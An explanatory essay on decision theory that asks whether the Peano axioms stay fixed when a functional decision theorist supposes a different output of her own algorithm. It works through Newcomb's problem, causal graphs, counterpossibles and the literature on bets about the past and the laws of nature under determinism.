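# Whether the Peano axioms are upstream of an agent's algorithm in decision theory

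## What does it mean to call a fact upstream of a decision?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things she does not know or control. In most versions, the agent supposes that she takes one option, estimates what would then happen, does the same for each of the others, and picks the option with the best prospects. She will take only one option, so most of these suppositions are false, and she needs a rule for what else to change when she makes each one. A fact is *upstream* of her decision if she holds it fixed whichever option she supposes, and *downstream* if it may vary with the option. If she is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, whether it rains is upstream and whether her coat gets wet is downstream.

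Decision theorists disagree about which facts are upstream of a decision. Functional decision theory (FDT) takes an unusual position, because an agent who follows it supposes different outputs of her own decision algorithm. An algorithm's output is a fact of arithmetic, so supposing a different output means supposing that a fact of arithmetic is different. It is not obvious how much of the rest of arithmetic would also have to change, and in particular whether the Peano axioms, the standard starting assumptions about the natural numbers, would stay the same.

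### Newcomb's problem

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which sets out FDT at length, uses the following figures. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast her choice, put the million in box B if and only if it forecast that she would take only box B, and left.

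| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under all three relevant theories, the agent should maximise expected utility. She multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option (here, in dollars) by its probability on the supposition that she takes the option, then adds up the products. The theories differ on what "on the supposition" means.

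Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent evaluates an option by conditioning her beliefs on taking it, as if she had learned that she took it. She therefore uses every correlation she believes in between the act and other facts. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she would be 99% confident that the predictor had foreseen it, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both boxes, she would give box B only a 1% chance of being full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. This method requires the act to have a probability above zero. If an agent is already certain that she will take one box, her probabilities conditional on taking both are undefined. This limitation will matter when the agent supposes a mathematical falsehood.

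Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent asks what the act would bring about. Box B is already full or already empty, and nothing she does now will change that. Let p be her probability that it is full. She uses the same p whether she supposes she takes one box or both, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. She therefore takes both boxes, whatever p is. Causal decision theorists also argue from dominance. One option dominates another if it does better in every state that is independent of the choice, and two-boxing does better by $1,000 in both columns of the table. The argument works only if the columns are independent of the choice, which a one-boxer may want to deny.

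Brian Skyrms wrote the division between upstream and downstream facts straight into the formula for expected utility. In Skyrms's version of CDT from the early 1980s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside its rivals, K₁, K₂ and so on are the possible full specifications of everything the agent's act may not influence, and C₁, C₂ and so on are specifications of things it may. The expected utility of an act A is then

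Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) U(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A).

The term P(Kᵢ) does not contain A, so each K has the same probability whichever act the agent supposes, while the probabilities of the Cs are reassessed for each act. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B belong among the Ks. On the usual view, the whole past and the laws of nature do too. The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses a pair of bets to argue against CDT on the basis of this commitment.

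### Setting a node and following the arrows

Skyrms's formula takes the list of Ks as given. A more mechanical way to find out what belongs on it uses causal graphs, in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another where the first directly affects the second. Behind the arrows stand equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates them with a gas grill:

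- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If someone has connected the gas, turned the knob to 3, pressed the igniter and put the meat on, then the gas level and the flame are both 3, and the meat comes out well done.

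To find out by *intervention* what would have happened if the flame had been low, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1, leave every other equation alone, and solve again. The meat now comes out rare, but the knob and the gas level are both still at 3, because no arrow leads from the flame back to them. In the graph, the intervention cuts the arrows that point into the node, and the change then runs forward along the arrows that point out of it. A person who merely *learned* that the flame was low would instead conclude that somebody had turned the knob down. This is conditioning, which runs backwards along the arrows as easily as forwards.

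A node itself and everything reachable from it by following arrows forward are downstream of the node. Everything else is upstream. The river metaphor is slightly misleading here because it suggests that only the node's causes are upstream, such as the gas knob in the case of the flame. Whether the meat is on the grill doesn't cause the flame, but it is also upstream because it keeps its value when someone sets the flame, which is all that matters for a decision.

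In these terms, a CDT agent sets the node for her act. In Newcomb's problem, her predisposition to one-box or two-box affects both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in box B. Setting the act removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act. No arrow runs from the act to box B, so the probability that the box is full stays at p.

A second case applies the method to a fact that should be held fixed. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, discuss an agent who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter arrives. An EDT agent pays, because given the letter, paying is conclusive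 evidence that the house has no termites. A CDT agent refuses. On her graph the infestation and the letter are both upstream of the payment, so the probability of termites is the same whether she pays or not, and paying just loses her $1,000. Most people who think the case through agree with the CDT agent. FDT also recommends refusing, but uses a different graph.

### Setting the algorithm instead of the act

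According to FDT, an agent should think of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, one that takes her beliefs, her goals and her situation and returns an act. The question she asks is what would happen if that function returned this output or that one. Formally the change from CDT is small. The agent still works with a graph and still intervenes on a node, but the node now stands for the output of her decision algorithm. "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action" is how Soares and Levinstein put it in a slogan. (Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a version of the same paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and it is the one philosophers tend to cite.)

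The intervention is moved because a single algorithm can run in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and neither signals the other. Yet if both work properly, both will show 7336, and someone who sees one display can infer the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. An accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem is like the second calculator. She need not be a copy of the agent, but she models the agent's algorithm well enough that her forecast and the agent's choice both subjunctively depend on the same mathematical fact.

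In the paper's account, subjunctive dependence does not require a shared causal history. Most calculators on Earth have common ancestors, so the paper's example puts the second calculator on the far side of the universe, where another species has discovered arithmetic independently. The two displays would still agree, and it would be strange to credit a common cause. Ordinary causal dependence counts as a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down what a calculator shows would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence does not count. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

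An FDT agent facing the two boxes draws arrows from her algorithm's output to her own act and to the prediction. When she sets the output to one-boxing, her body takes one box and the probability of a full box goes to 0.99, for an expected $990,000. When she sets it to two-boxing, that probability drops to 0.01 and the expectation is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but she calculates them differently, as the termite letter shows. On her graph the letter is downstream, since the predictor consulted a model of her algorithm before sending it. The termites are still upstream, because whether the house has them doesn't depend on how she decides, so she refuses to pay.

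An FDT agent may be nearly sure that she will one-box, and so nearly sure that box B is full, but this gives her no reason to take the other box too. She expects a full box because she expects her algorithm to return one-boxing. When she supposes taking both boxes, she supposes that the algorithm has returned something else, and under that supposition she no longer expects box B to be full.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, describes the algorithm's output as upstream of the decision, a kind of common cause of the choice and the prediction. This correctly describes how FDT differs from CDT. A CDT agent varies her act and, in effect, holds her algorithm's output fixed. An FDT agent intervenes one step further up, on that output, so she can vary some things that are upstream of the decision for CDT.

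Yudkowsky and Soares also use the calculators to reply to the argument from dominance. They argue that imagining a switch from one box to two while the prediction stays fixed is like imagining that a sound calculator working on 6288 + 1048 shows 3159 while the sum remains 7336. The comparison has some force against CDT, but in the corresponding case FDT would have to suppose that 6288 + 1048 *is* 3159, and that both calculators show 3159 for that reason.

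A conditional whose "if" part is impossible in this way is a *counterpossible*. A given function on a given input necessarily has the output it does, so all but one of the suppositions an FDT agent makes about her own algorithm's output are impossible. FDT's creators leave open how she should work out what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the agent's beliefs revised to fit a scenario where the sentence is true, but they report that nobody knows how to define one. Instead they assume that the agent already has a graph of how logical variables affect everything else, and they intervene on that graph. They think learning the graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Soares and Levinstein also concede that there is no full theory of such conditionals, but maintain that in their own examples it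 is clear what the agent should suppose. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the problem can be solved but that the choice among solutions is unsettled. *Pragmatic FDT and Predictors as Game Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sketches a version of FDT that ignores counterpossibles entirely.

The gap matters little in Newcomb's problem. The agent only needs to assume that the outputs of different instances of one function change together, which everyone who accepts FDT accepts. The gap matters more when a bet's payoff depends on what arithmetic proves. The agent then has to know which parts of mathematics are downstream of her algorithm's output, and she can't work that out from a rule about copies and predictors.

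### Axioms, theorems and the outputs of programs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its vocabulary consists of zero, "the successor of" (the next number up), addition, multiplication and the usual logical words. Its axioms, in plain language, are these:

- Zero is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
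- Any number plus zero is that number, and x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y.
- Any number times zero is zero, and x times the successor of y is x × y, plus x.
- Induction: if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. There is one such axiom for each property that the vocabulary can express, so the full list is infinite.

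An *axiom* is a sentence that the theory starts from. A *theorem* is a sentence that we can derive from the axioms by the rules of logic in finitely many steps. "PA proves a sentence" means that such a derivation exists, whether or not anyone has written it down. The calculators' sum, 6288 + 1048 = 7336, is a theorem but not an axiom. To derive it, we write 1048 as zero with "successor of" applied 1,048 times. We then apply the second addition rule 1,048 times, each time moving one "successor of" to the outside, and apply the rule for adding zero once. The result is the 1,048th successor of 6288, which is 7336.

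The axioms don't mention programs or agents, but their theorems cover both because arithmetic can describe computation. A program's run is a list of machine states, each following from the one before by fixed rules. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to code a finite list of numbers using only addition and multiplication. The claim that a program halts on a given input with output y can therefore be written as the arithmetical claim that some number codes a complete run of the program, starting from that input and ending in y.

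Suppose that the program halts with output y. Then some number codes a complete run ending in y, and we can verify in PA that it does, by the same kind of calculation as the long addition above. So PA proves the output of every program that halts. PA also proves that a deterministic program never has two complete runs from the same input with different outputs, because each state determines the next. So for any other output z, PA proves that the program does not return z. If PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, then it does not also prove that the program returns z. (An inconsistent theory proves every sentence.) This guarantee covers only programs that halt, which include any decision algorithm that delivers an act. Some other programs run forever without PA being able to prove that they do.

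*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives about the simplest possible example, an agent whose whole program is to return "Refuse". PA proves that this agent does not return "Pay". For a more complex agent, the proof is longer and may be far too long for anyone to find before the agent acts, but it still exists. The agent may well not know the proof's conclusion. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats claims about the outputs of long-running computations as arithmetical claims to which a reasoner can sensibly assign probabilities before it can work out the answer. An agent that is still deliberating is in that position with regard to its own output.

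These theorems are about the algorithm, not the physical system that runs it. PA does not determine whether a particular calculator has a loose wire or whether a particular person decides by a particular function. But once the function and its input are fixed, arithmetic determines the output. If an FDT agent's algorithm returns one-boxing, PA proves that it does, so when she supposes that it returns two-boxing, she supposes the negation of a theorem.

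*Betting on Logic*, an online post, presents FDT with a bet on what PA proves about the bettor. Its readers disagree about how to interpret the bet. Some argue by analogy with CDT that an agent who treats history and the laws of nature as beyond her control should treat the Peano axioms the same way if she moves to FDT. "What could be more upstream?" one participant asks. Another grants that the axioms are upstream but holds that what they prove about a particular algorithm depends on what that algorithm is, and so is downstream of its output. Each remark sounds right on its own, but the axioms and the theorem cannot vary independently, because a finite chain of logical steps leads from one to the other. If an agent supposes that her algorithm returns something other than what it does return, what happens to the axioms and to what they prove?

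## How does holding the past and the laws fixed cause trouble for causal decision theory?

A CDT agent usually holds both the past and the laws of nature fixed, but if the laws are deterministic, the two together allow only one act. Ahmed used this fact to construct two bets, one on the past and one on the laws, and CDT seems to handle both badly. Both bets appear in the same chapter of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An early draft, *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010), gives the bet on the past in full.

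### Betting on the Past

In the draft, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition, P, and she must take one of them. P is the proposition that the state of the world yesterday was one that would cause Suzie to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie believes that earlier causes determine everything she does. She also believes that she is free, at least in the sense that it is worth using a decision theory to choose what to do. Philosophers call this common view soft determinism.

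If Suzie takes Bet 2, something in the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, nothing in the past caused her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. She can work this out before she chooses, so an EDT agent takes Bet 2.

A CDT agent reasons differently. P is about yesterday, and nothing she does now will change yesterday, so she gives P the same probability p whichever bet she supposes she takes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out what follows:

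- Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1.
- Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every value of p. Suppose Suzie is nearly sure that she will take Bet 2, with p at 0.99. She then values Bet 1 at $9.89 and Bet 2 at $0.89. Almost all of that $9.89 comes from the top left cell of the table, where the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 and she takes Bet 1 anyway. If determinism is true, nobody ends up in that cell.

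Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist can't cross out the top left and bottom right cells, even though Suzie knows that neither will come about. Crossing them out would leave her comparing a loss of $1 with a gain of $1. But before she decides, Suzie gives P some probability above zero. If that probability is the same on the supposition that she takes Bet 1, then the top left cell has a weight above zero too. Crossing it out would let the probability of P vary with the act, and a CDT agent refuses to let the probabilities of box B's contents vary with the act in Newcomb's problem.

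Someone who takes both boxes in front of an infallible predictor also ends up poorer than someone who takes one, and causal decision theorists accept that result. Ahmed thinks Suzie's case is harder for them to accept, for two reasons. First, everyone Ahmed told about it, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. This included the causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommends anything else. Second, soft determinists exist and need advice, while an infallible predictor is science fiction.

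A causal decision theorist might also say that if determinism is true then Suzie isn't really choosing. Ahmed answers with a version for chancy laws. Let Q be a past state that has a probability of 20% if she takes Bet 1 and 80% if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 now pays $3 if Q and −$1 if not, and Bet 2 pays $1 if Q and −$3 if not. With the probability of Q held fixed, Bet 1's expected payoff is $2 higher, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. A causal decision theorist can accept this version more easily, because it has the structure of Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, where CDT agents also do worse on average.

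### Small miracles and a bet on the laws

Many versions of CDT use counterfactual conditionals, which are claims about what would happen if something were so. The agent weights each outcome by her probability that it would come about if she took the option. The usual account of when these conditionals are true is David Lewis's, on which "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when, among the possible worlds where A happens, C holds at those most like ours.

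For ordinary acts, the most similar worlds share our whole history until shortly before the act. Then a *small miracle* occurs, a breach of our laws just big enough to bring the act about, and everything follows our laws again afterwards. In Ahmed's example, Richard Nixon did not press the button on a washing machine. In the closest worlds where he does, everything goes as it did here until a moment beforehand, when perhaps a neuron fires in his brain that did not fire here. He presses the button, and his clothes are ready an hour later.

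Kment describes a trade-off between keeping the past and keeping the laws when we imagine an agent acting differently. Ideally we would keep both. In a deterministic world, no alternative act allows this, so Lewis keeps nearly all of the past and accepts a small violation of the laws.

To apply the account to Suzie, Ahmed makes P more precise. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day of 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers her hand. Because "the actual laws" always refers to the laws of our world, whether P holds at another world depends only on what that world was like in 10 million BC. Suppose Suzie is in fact going to lower her hand. In the closest worlds where she raises it, the distant past is the same, so P is still true, and a small miracle lifts her hand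 and she collects $10.

Ahmed then points out that in the worlds a Lewisian considers, someone who raises her hand wins only if a law has failed. The payoffs therefore depend on whether the laws hold. If they do, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. If they don't, Bet 1 wins $10 and Bet 2 loses $10. So Suzie would in effect be betting at ten to one that a law of nature is about to fail, although she is certain that none will.

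Ahmed's second case makes the laws themselves the subject of the bet. Wolfgang Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, tells it as follows. An agent has strong evidence for L, a deterministic theory of the fundamental laws. Her colleagues ask her to affirm or deny L, and all she wants is to signal the truth. It seems obvious that she should affirm it. If she uses CDT with Lewis's conditionals, however, she has to consider these possibilities:

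- L is true and she is going to affirm it. If she denied it instead, the past would be the same, so L would be false and her denial would be correct. She signals a truth either way.
- L is true and she is going to deny it. If she affirmed it instead, L would be false and her affirmation would be wrong. She signals a falsehood either way.
- L is false, and would still be false whichever she did. Denying it is correct and affirming it is wrong.

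Denying L is never worse, and in the last of these cases it is better. She is not absolutely certain of L, so that case has some probability, and she should therefore deny a theory she believes. Schwarz imagines her explaining this to a colleague, to whom she would have to say that she believes L but that L would have been false if she had affirmed it.

### Why she can't hold both fixed

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, uses a matched pair of betting problems to show that the obvious repair, holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary, replaces one problem with another. In the first, bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. The agent is certain that no miracle ever happens, so she is certain that *a* would in fact pay her $10 and *b* only $1.

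On Lewis's account, if the agent takes *a*, then had she taken *b* there would have been a miracle and she would have won $11. If she takes *b*, then had she taken *a* there would have been a miracle and she would have won nothing. Either way, *b* pays a dollar more than *a*, so CDT recommends *b*. Gallow's second bet replaces "there is no miracle" with "the universe began in state *c*", which the agent is also certain of. If the laws stay fixed and the past varies with her choice, the calculation is the same and CDT again recommends *b*.

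According to Schwarz, the trouble arises because the facts outside an agent's control are not *closed under logical consequence* if the world is deterministic. That is, some of what follows from those facts is within her control. The distant past and the laws are both outside her control, but together they entail her act, which she does control. If she holds fixed everything outside her control and everything that follows from it, she can't suppose a different act.

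Skyrms's formula has the same problem. If each K includes both the past and a set of deterministic laws, it is consistent with only one act, so the probabilities the formula needs for any other act are undefined.

Similarly, an algorithm's output follows from the Peano axioms once the program and its input are given. An agent who wants to hold the axioms fixed and vary the output must therefore also either give up closure or let something vary that seemed to be upstream. In the physical case, she can at least choose between varying the past and varying the laws.

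Schwarz adds a case that causes trouble even for EDT. The agent has strong and independent evidence both for L and for a claim about the early universe which, together with L, entails that she will affirm. Her colleagues now ask her to affirm or deny the conjunction of the two. Given her evidence, she should affirm it. But the conjunction is logically inconsistent with her denying it, so if we suppose that she denies it, by any method of supposing, it is certainly false and her denial is certainly correct. If she affirms it, she is only very likely to be correct. Denying it therefore ranks higher under any theory that evaluates options by supposing them. This result is perhaps less embarrassing than the others, because anyone who denied the conjunction would have signalled a truth.

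### A bet settled by watching the act

Nobody has a record of the state of the world in 10 million BC, but Billy could find out whether P is true by watching Suzie's hand and inferring what the past must have been like. Schwarz (2021), in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, objects that the payoffs then depend on what Suzie's hand does, not on the past. She is betting on her own act, which she controls. Raising her hand would cost her $1 and lowering it would earn her $1, so CDT recommends Bet 2, as everyone else does.

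The wording of P causes a related problem. As first stated, P is the claim that the past was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. Schwarz argues that this is little more than the claim that she will take Bet 2, and not by chance. She can make that false by taking Bet 1, so P is within her control and CDT again recommends Bet 2.

Schwarz thinks the phrase "the actual laws" in the more careful wording is no safer, and illustrates why with a bet on the sentence "everything is just as it actually is". Betting on it wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Betting against it loses $1 if it is true and wins $10 if it is false. The sentence looks like a logical truth, so the agent should bet on it. But if she had bet against it, something would have been different from how it actually is, so it seems she would have won $10. The sentence expresses two propositions. One is trivial and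 true at every possible world, while the other describes our world in full detail and is true only there. People who judge that she should bet on the sentence have the trivial proposition in mind, but the counterfactual calculation uses the detailed one.

To avoid this ambiguity, Schwarz names a particular deterministic theory and treats P as a long list of possible states of the ancient world, any of which would lead to a lowered hand under that theory. The agent badly wants one of those states to have obtained, and she also mildly enjoys raising her hand. This version looks to Schwarz like Newcomb's problem. The ancient state works like a prediction that she will lower her hand. It would be good news, but she can't do anything about it, and she can still enjoy raising her hand. Schwarz has the intuition, though not a strong one, that she should raise it and that only the bet on the laws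 seriously threatens CDT.

This explains why so many people choose Bet 2 without hesitation, but it doesn't remove the sure loss. Even if Billy consulted a perfect record of 10 million BC, everyone who raised their hand in a deterministic world would find that P was false and pay him $1. The way he settles the bet affects only what Suzie would have won by acting differently, and CDT and EDT disagree about whether that should matter to her.

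### Letting the past vary, or refusing the case

Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, the laws would still have held, but the past would have been different all the way back. The differences could be microscopic for most of history. An agent who combines CDT with this view takes Bet 2, because P would have been false if she had raised her hand. She also affirms the laws she believes in, since they would be the same whatever she did.

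One problem is Gallow's second bet, where the agent turns down a certain $10 because she thinks the universe would have begun differently if she had taken the other bet. Kment gives a more direct counterpart to Ahmed's case. The payoffs are the same as Suzie's, but the proposition is now that the laws, whatever they are, together with the world's actual state at noon yesterday, rule out her raising her hand. Dorr's view holds the laws fixed, so this proposition has the same truth value whether we suppose that she raises her hand or that she doesn't, and raising it is again ahead by 9. A defender can reply that the agents in such cases care about something very strange, the microscopic details of the past, and that our intuitions about them deserve little trust.

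Schwarz raises a different objection, that the view abandons part of the motivation for CDT. It implies that the agent should lower her hand because the past she wants would then have obtained. But that past would not have obtained *because* she lowered her hand, and nothing good results from her lowering it. Schwarz asks why the act should then count as good, but would still choose Dorr's version of CDT over EDT.

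James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, responds differently in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. If the deterministic theory is true, only one of the agent's options is possible, and she isn't really facing a choice. Joyce concludes that she should evaluate her options on the assumption that the theory is false, even if she is confident that it is true. On that assumption, both acts are possible whatever the past was like, and the dominance argument for Bet 1 works without any impossible cells.

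Kment doubts that determinism abolishes decisions, since the past might determine an act by determining that someone decides on it. He also shows a drawback of Joyce's advice by describing a bet offered to an agent who is very confident that determinism is true. If she bets on determinism, she wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. An agent who considers only the case where determinism is false will bet against it, because in that case she wins $1 instead of nothing.

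In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren blame the problem on the standard account of counterfactuals, which makes deterministic laws "modally fragile", meaning that if anyone had acted otherwise, the laws would have been different. One of their remedies adds impossible worlds, where the agent acts differently even though the past and the laws are the same as in the actual world. They also explore the idea that the bet on the laws is not a genuine decision. On this view, Kment explains, a decision is genuine only if what each option would lead to doesn't depend on which option the agent takes, and the bet on the laws fails this condition.

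For the bet on the past, the same two philosophers had already proposed that an agent should ignore any outcome that she is certain would require a broken law. Suzie then ignores winning with a raised hand and losing with a lowered one, and takes Bet 2. Kment objects that this repair fails when the outcome also depends on chance. Suppose a coin tossed yesterday had a 60% chance of landing tails. If Suzie raises her hand, she wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She could now win or lose with either act without a broken law, so she ignores no outcomes. Holding P fixed, and giving it probability p, she values raising her hand at 0.6p + 0.4 and lowering it at 0.6p, so she raises it. But P is false if she raises her hand and true if she lowers it, so she wins 40% of the time by raising it and would win 60%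 of the time by lowering it.

### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that no refinement of the same general kind will give a causal decision theorist everything she wants. The proof covers every *suppositional* theory, meaning every theory on which an option's value is its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. These theories, which include EDT and most versions of CDT, differ only in how the agent revises her probabilities when she supposes an act. Elga requires only that the act has probability 1 after the revision.

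Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she now raises her hand. (In Suzie's case the proposition was about a lowered hand.) Elga gives the agent two decision problems with the same two acts. In the first, raising her hand affirms D and not raising it denies D, and she gets one unit of value for being right. In the second, she gets a large amount M if H is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus T if she doesn't raise her hand. The second problem has the structure of Newcomb's problem, where H being true corresponds to the million dollars being in the box, and T corresponds to the thousand.

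Her probabilities on each supposition can be written like this:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she does not | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from logic. If D is true and she raises her hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have been one that leads to a raised hand, so H is true. If D is true and she doesn't raise it, H is false.

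In the first problem, affirming D is worth a and denying it is worth d + f. If she should affirm, then a > d + f. In the second problem, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and not raising it is worth Md + T. A two-boxer wants not raising it to be worth more however small T is compared with M, which requires that a + b ≤ d. Together, these requirements give d ≥ a + b ≥ a > d + f ≥ d, which is a contradiction.

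An EDT agent avoids the trouble because she is happy to raise her hand in the second problem. A causal decision theorist has to give up affirming D, two-boxing on the past, or suppositional theories. Elga mentions one way to give up affirming D, which is to hold that if laws are only summaries of what happens, people have some causal influence over which laws hold. Adam Bales has expressed some sympathy for this idea. Some non-suppositional theories give both verdicts, such as Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, but it faces counterexamples of its own. Elga finds each of the three assumptions attractive and doesn't say which should be given up.

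A second result in the same paper gives a quantitative version of Schwarz's point about closure. Suppose the agent holds the probabilities of H and D fixed, whichever act she supposes. On the supposition that she raises her hand, D is true only if H is, so D can't be more probable than H. On the supposition that she doesn't, D is true only if H is false, so D can't be more probable than not-H. The probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1, so the probability of D is at most one half. An agent can therefore hold both the past and the laws fixed in this sense only if she is no more confident in the laws than in their negation.

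### Probabilities that move during deliberation

Elga's proof assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco denies that the agent has to. The agent may start with the same probabilities, but as she leans towards an act, she learns something about what she will do, and so about what a good predictor would have foreseen.

In Fusco's example, a woman lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can take a free bus to Secaucus. Yesterday a very good predictor left $10 for her in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. She is 75% confident that she will stay and that the predictor foresaw it. By CDT, staying is then worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But if she sets off anyway, she becomes increasingly confident that the money is in Secaucus. Once she is more than 40% confident that she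 will go, going has the higher value. Whichever town she ends up in, she will believe that she did better than she would have in the other.

Deterministic laws are like a perfect predictor. An agent who leans towards affirming D becomes more confident that the past was bound to lead her to affirm it, and by the time she acts, affirming has the higher value. In the second problem, she leans towards keeping her hand down and becomes confident that H is false, but keeping it down is better by T at every stage. She reaches both verdicts Elga wanted, using different probabilities for each. If she faces both problems at once, Fusco adds up the payoffs and treats the result as a single new problem. As long as the reward for being right about D is at least as large as the bonus T, neither act dominates, and CDT does not commit her to keeping her hand down.

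Fusco's reply shows that Elga's algebra alone doesn't refute CDT, but the reply has limits. Fusco's preferred version of CDT permits the agent to end up affirming D, whereas Elga's intuition was that she is required to. The reply doesn't help anyone who thinks that Suzie should take Bet 2, because Bet 1 stays ahead by 9 however deliberation changes p. Fusco also declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, on the ground that the agent can decide what to do without knowing.

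### Supposing only what the facts allow

Kment changes CDT so that Suzie takes Bet 2. On Kment's theory, the agent holds fixed everything that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. When she evaluates an option, she first assumes that those facts leave the option possible. If Suzie is certain of determinism, raising her hand is possible only if P is false, so she values it at −$1. Lowering it is possible only if P is true, so she values it at $1.

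On this theory, an agent should follow EDT if she is certain that the facts beyond her influence determine her act, and CDT if she is certain that they don't. If she is uncertain, she should take a weighted average of the two.

A tiny change in an agent's beliefs can therefore change her choice. Kment considers someone facing Newcomb's problem who is 99% confident that the predictor is right and thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty. If she believes that the past gives one of her acts a 99.99% chance without quite determining it, she values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past does determine her act, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this change is reasonable, because an act that had a small chance is now impossible, which changes what she should assume when she evaluates it.

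The theory has a larger problem with agents who are already certain of determinism, because for them it is the same as EDT. Such an agent who received the termite letter would pay the $1,000, although paying has no effect on the termites. Many people became causal decision theorists to avoid that kind of advice.

Kment's theory doesn't always recommend affirming a probable law either. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is deciding whether to affirm or deny a possible law, L. She thinks it 60% likely that L is true and determines that she will deny it, 10% likely that L is true and determines that she will affirm it, and 30% likely that L is false and both acts are possible. To evaluate affirming L, she sets aside the 60% case, because affirming would be impossible in it. L is true in 10 of the remaining 40 percentage points, so she would be right with probability 1/4. To evaluate denying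 L, she sets aside the 10% case. L is false in 30 of the remaining 90 points, so she would be right with probability 1/3. The theory therefore recommends denying L, even though L is 70% likely overall, and Kment finds this plausible on reflection.

Ahmed recommends replacing causal decision theory with evidential decision theory, and thinking of a decision as a choice between roads that were always separate.

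### Keeping both and giving up closure

Gallow would rather keep CDT, hold the past and the laws fixed, and give up a principle of logic for counterfactuals. On this principle, if two things would both have been true had the agent chosen differently, then anything that follows from them together would also have been true. Without it, an agent can accept each of three claims about what would have happened had she chosen differently: that no law would have been broken, that the universe would have begun in the same state, and that her choice would have been different.

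Gallow gets this result by intervening on causal models. The model for the bet on a miracle has one variable for the agent's choice, one for whether there is a miracle, and one for her winnings, with arrows from the first two to the third. Suppose she took bet *a* and there was no miracle. To find what would have happened had she taken *b*, we set the choice to *b* and leave the miracle variable alone, because no arrow runs from the choice to it. She would have won $1, so she was right to take *a*. In the model for the bet on the past, the initial state of the universe replaces the miracle, and the result is the same.

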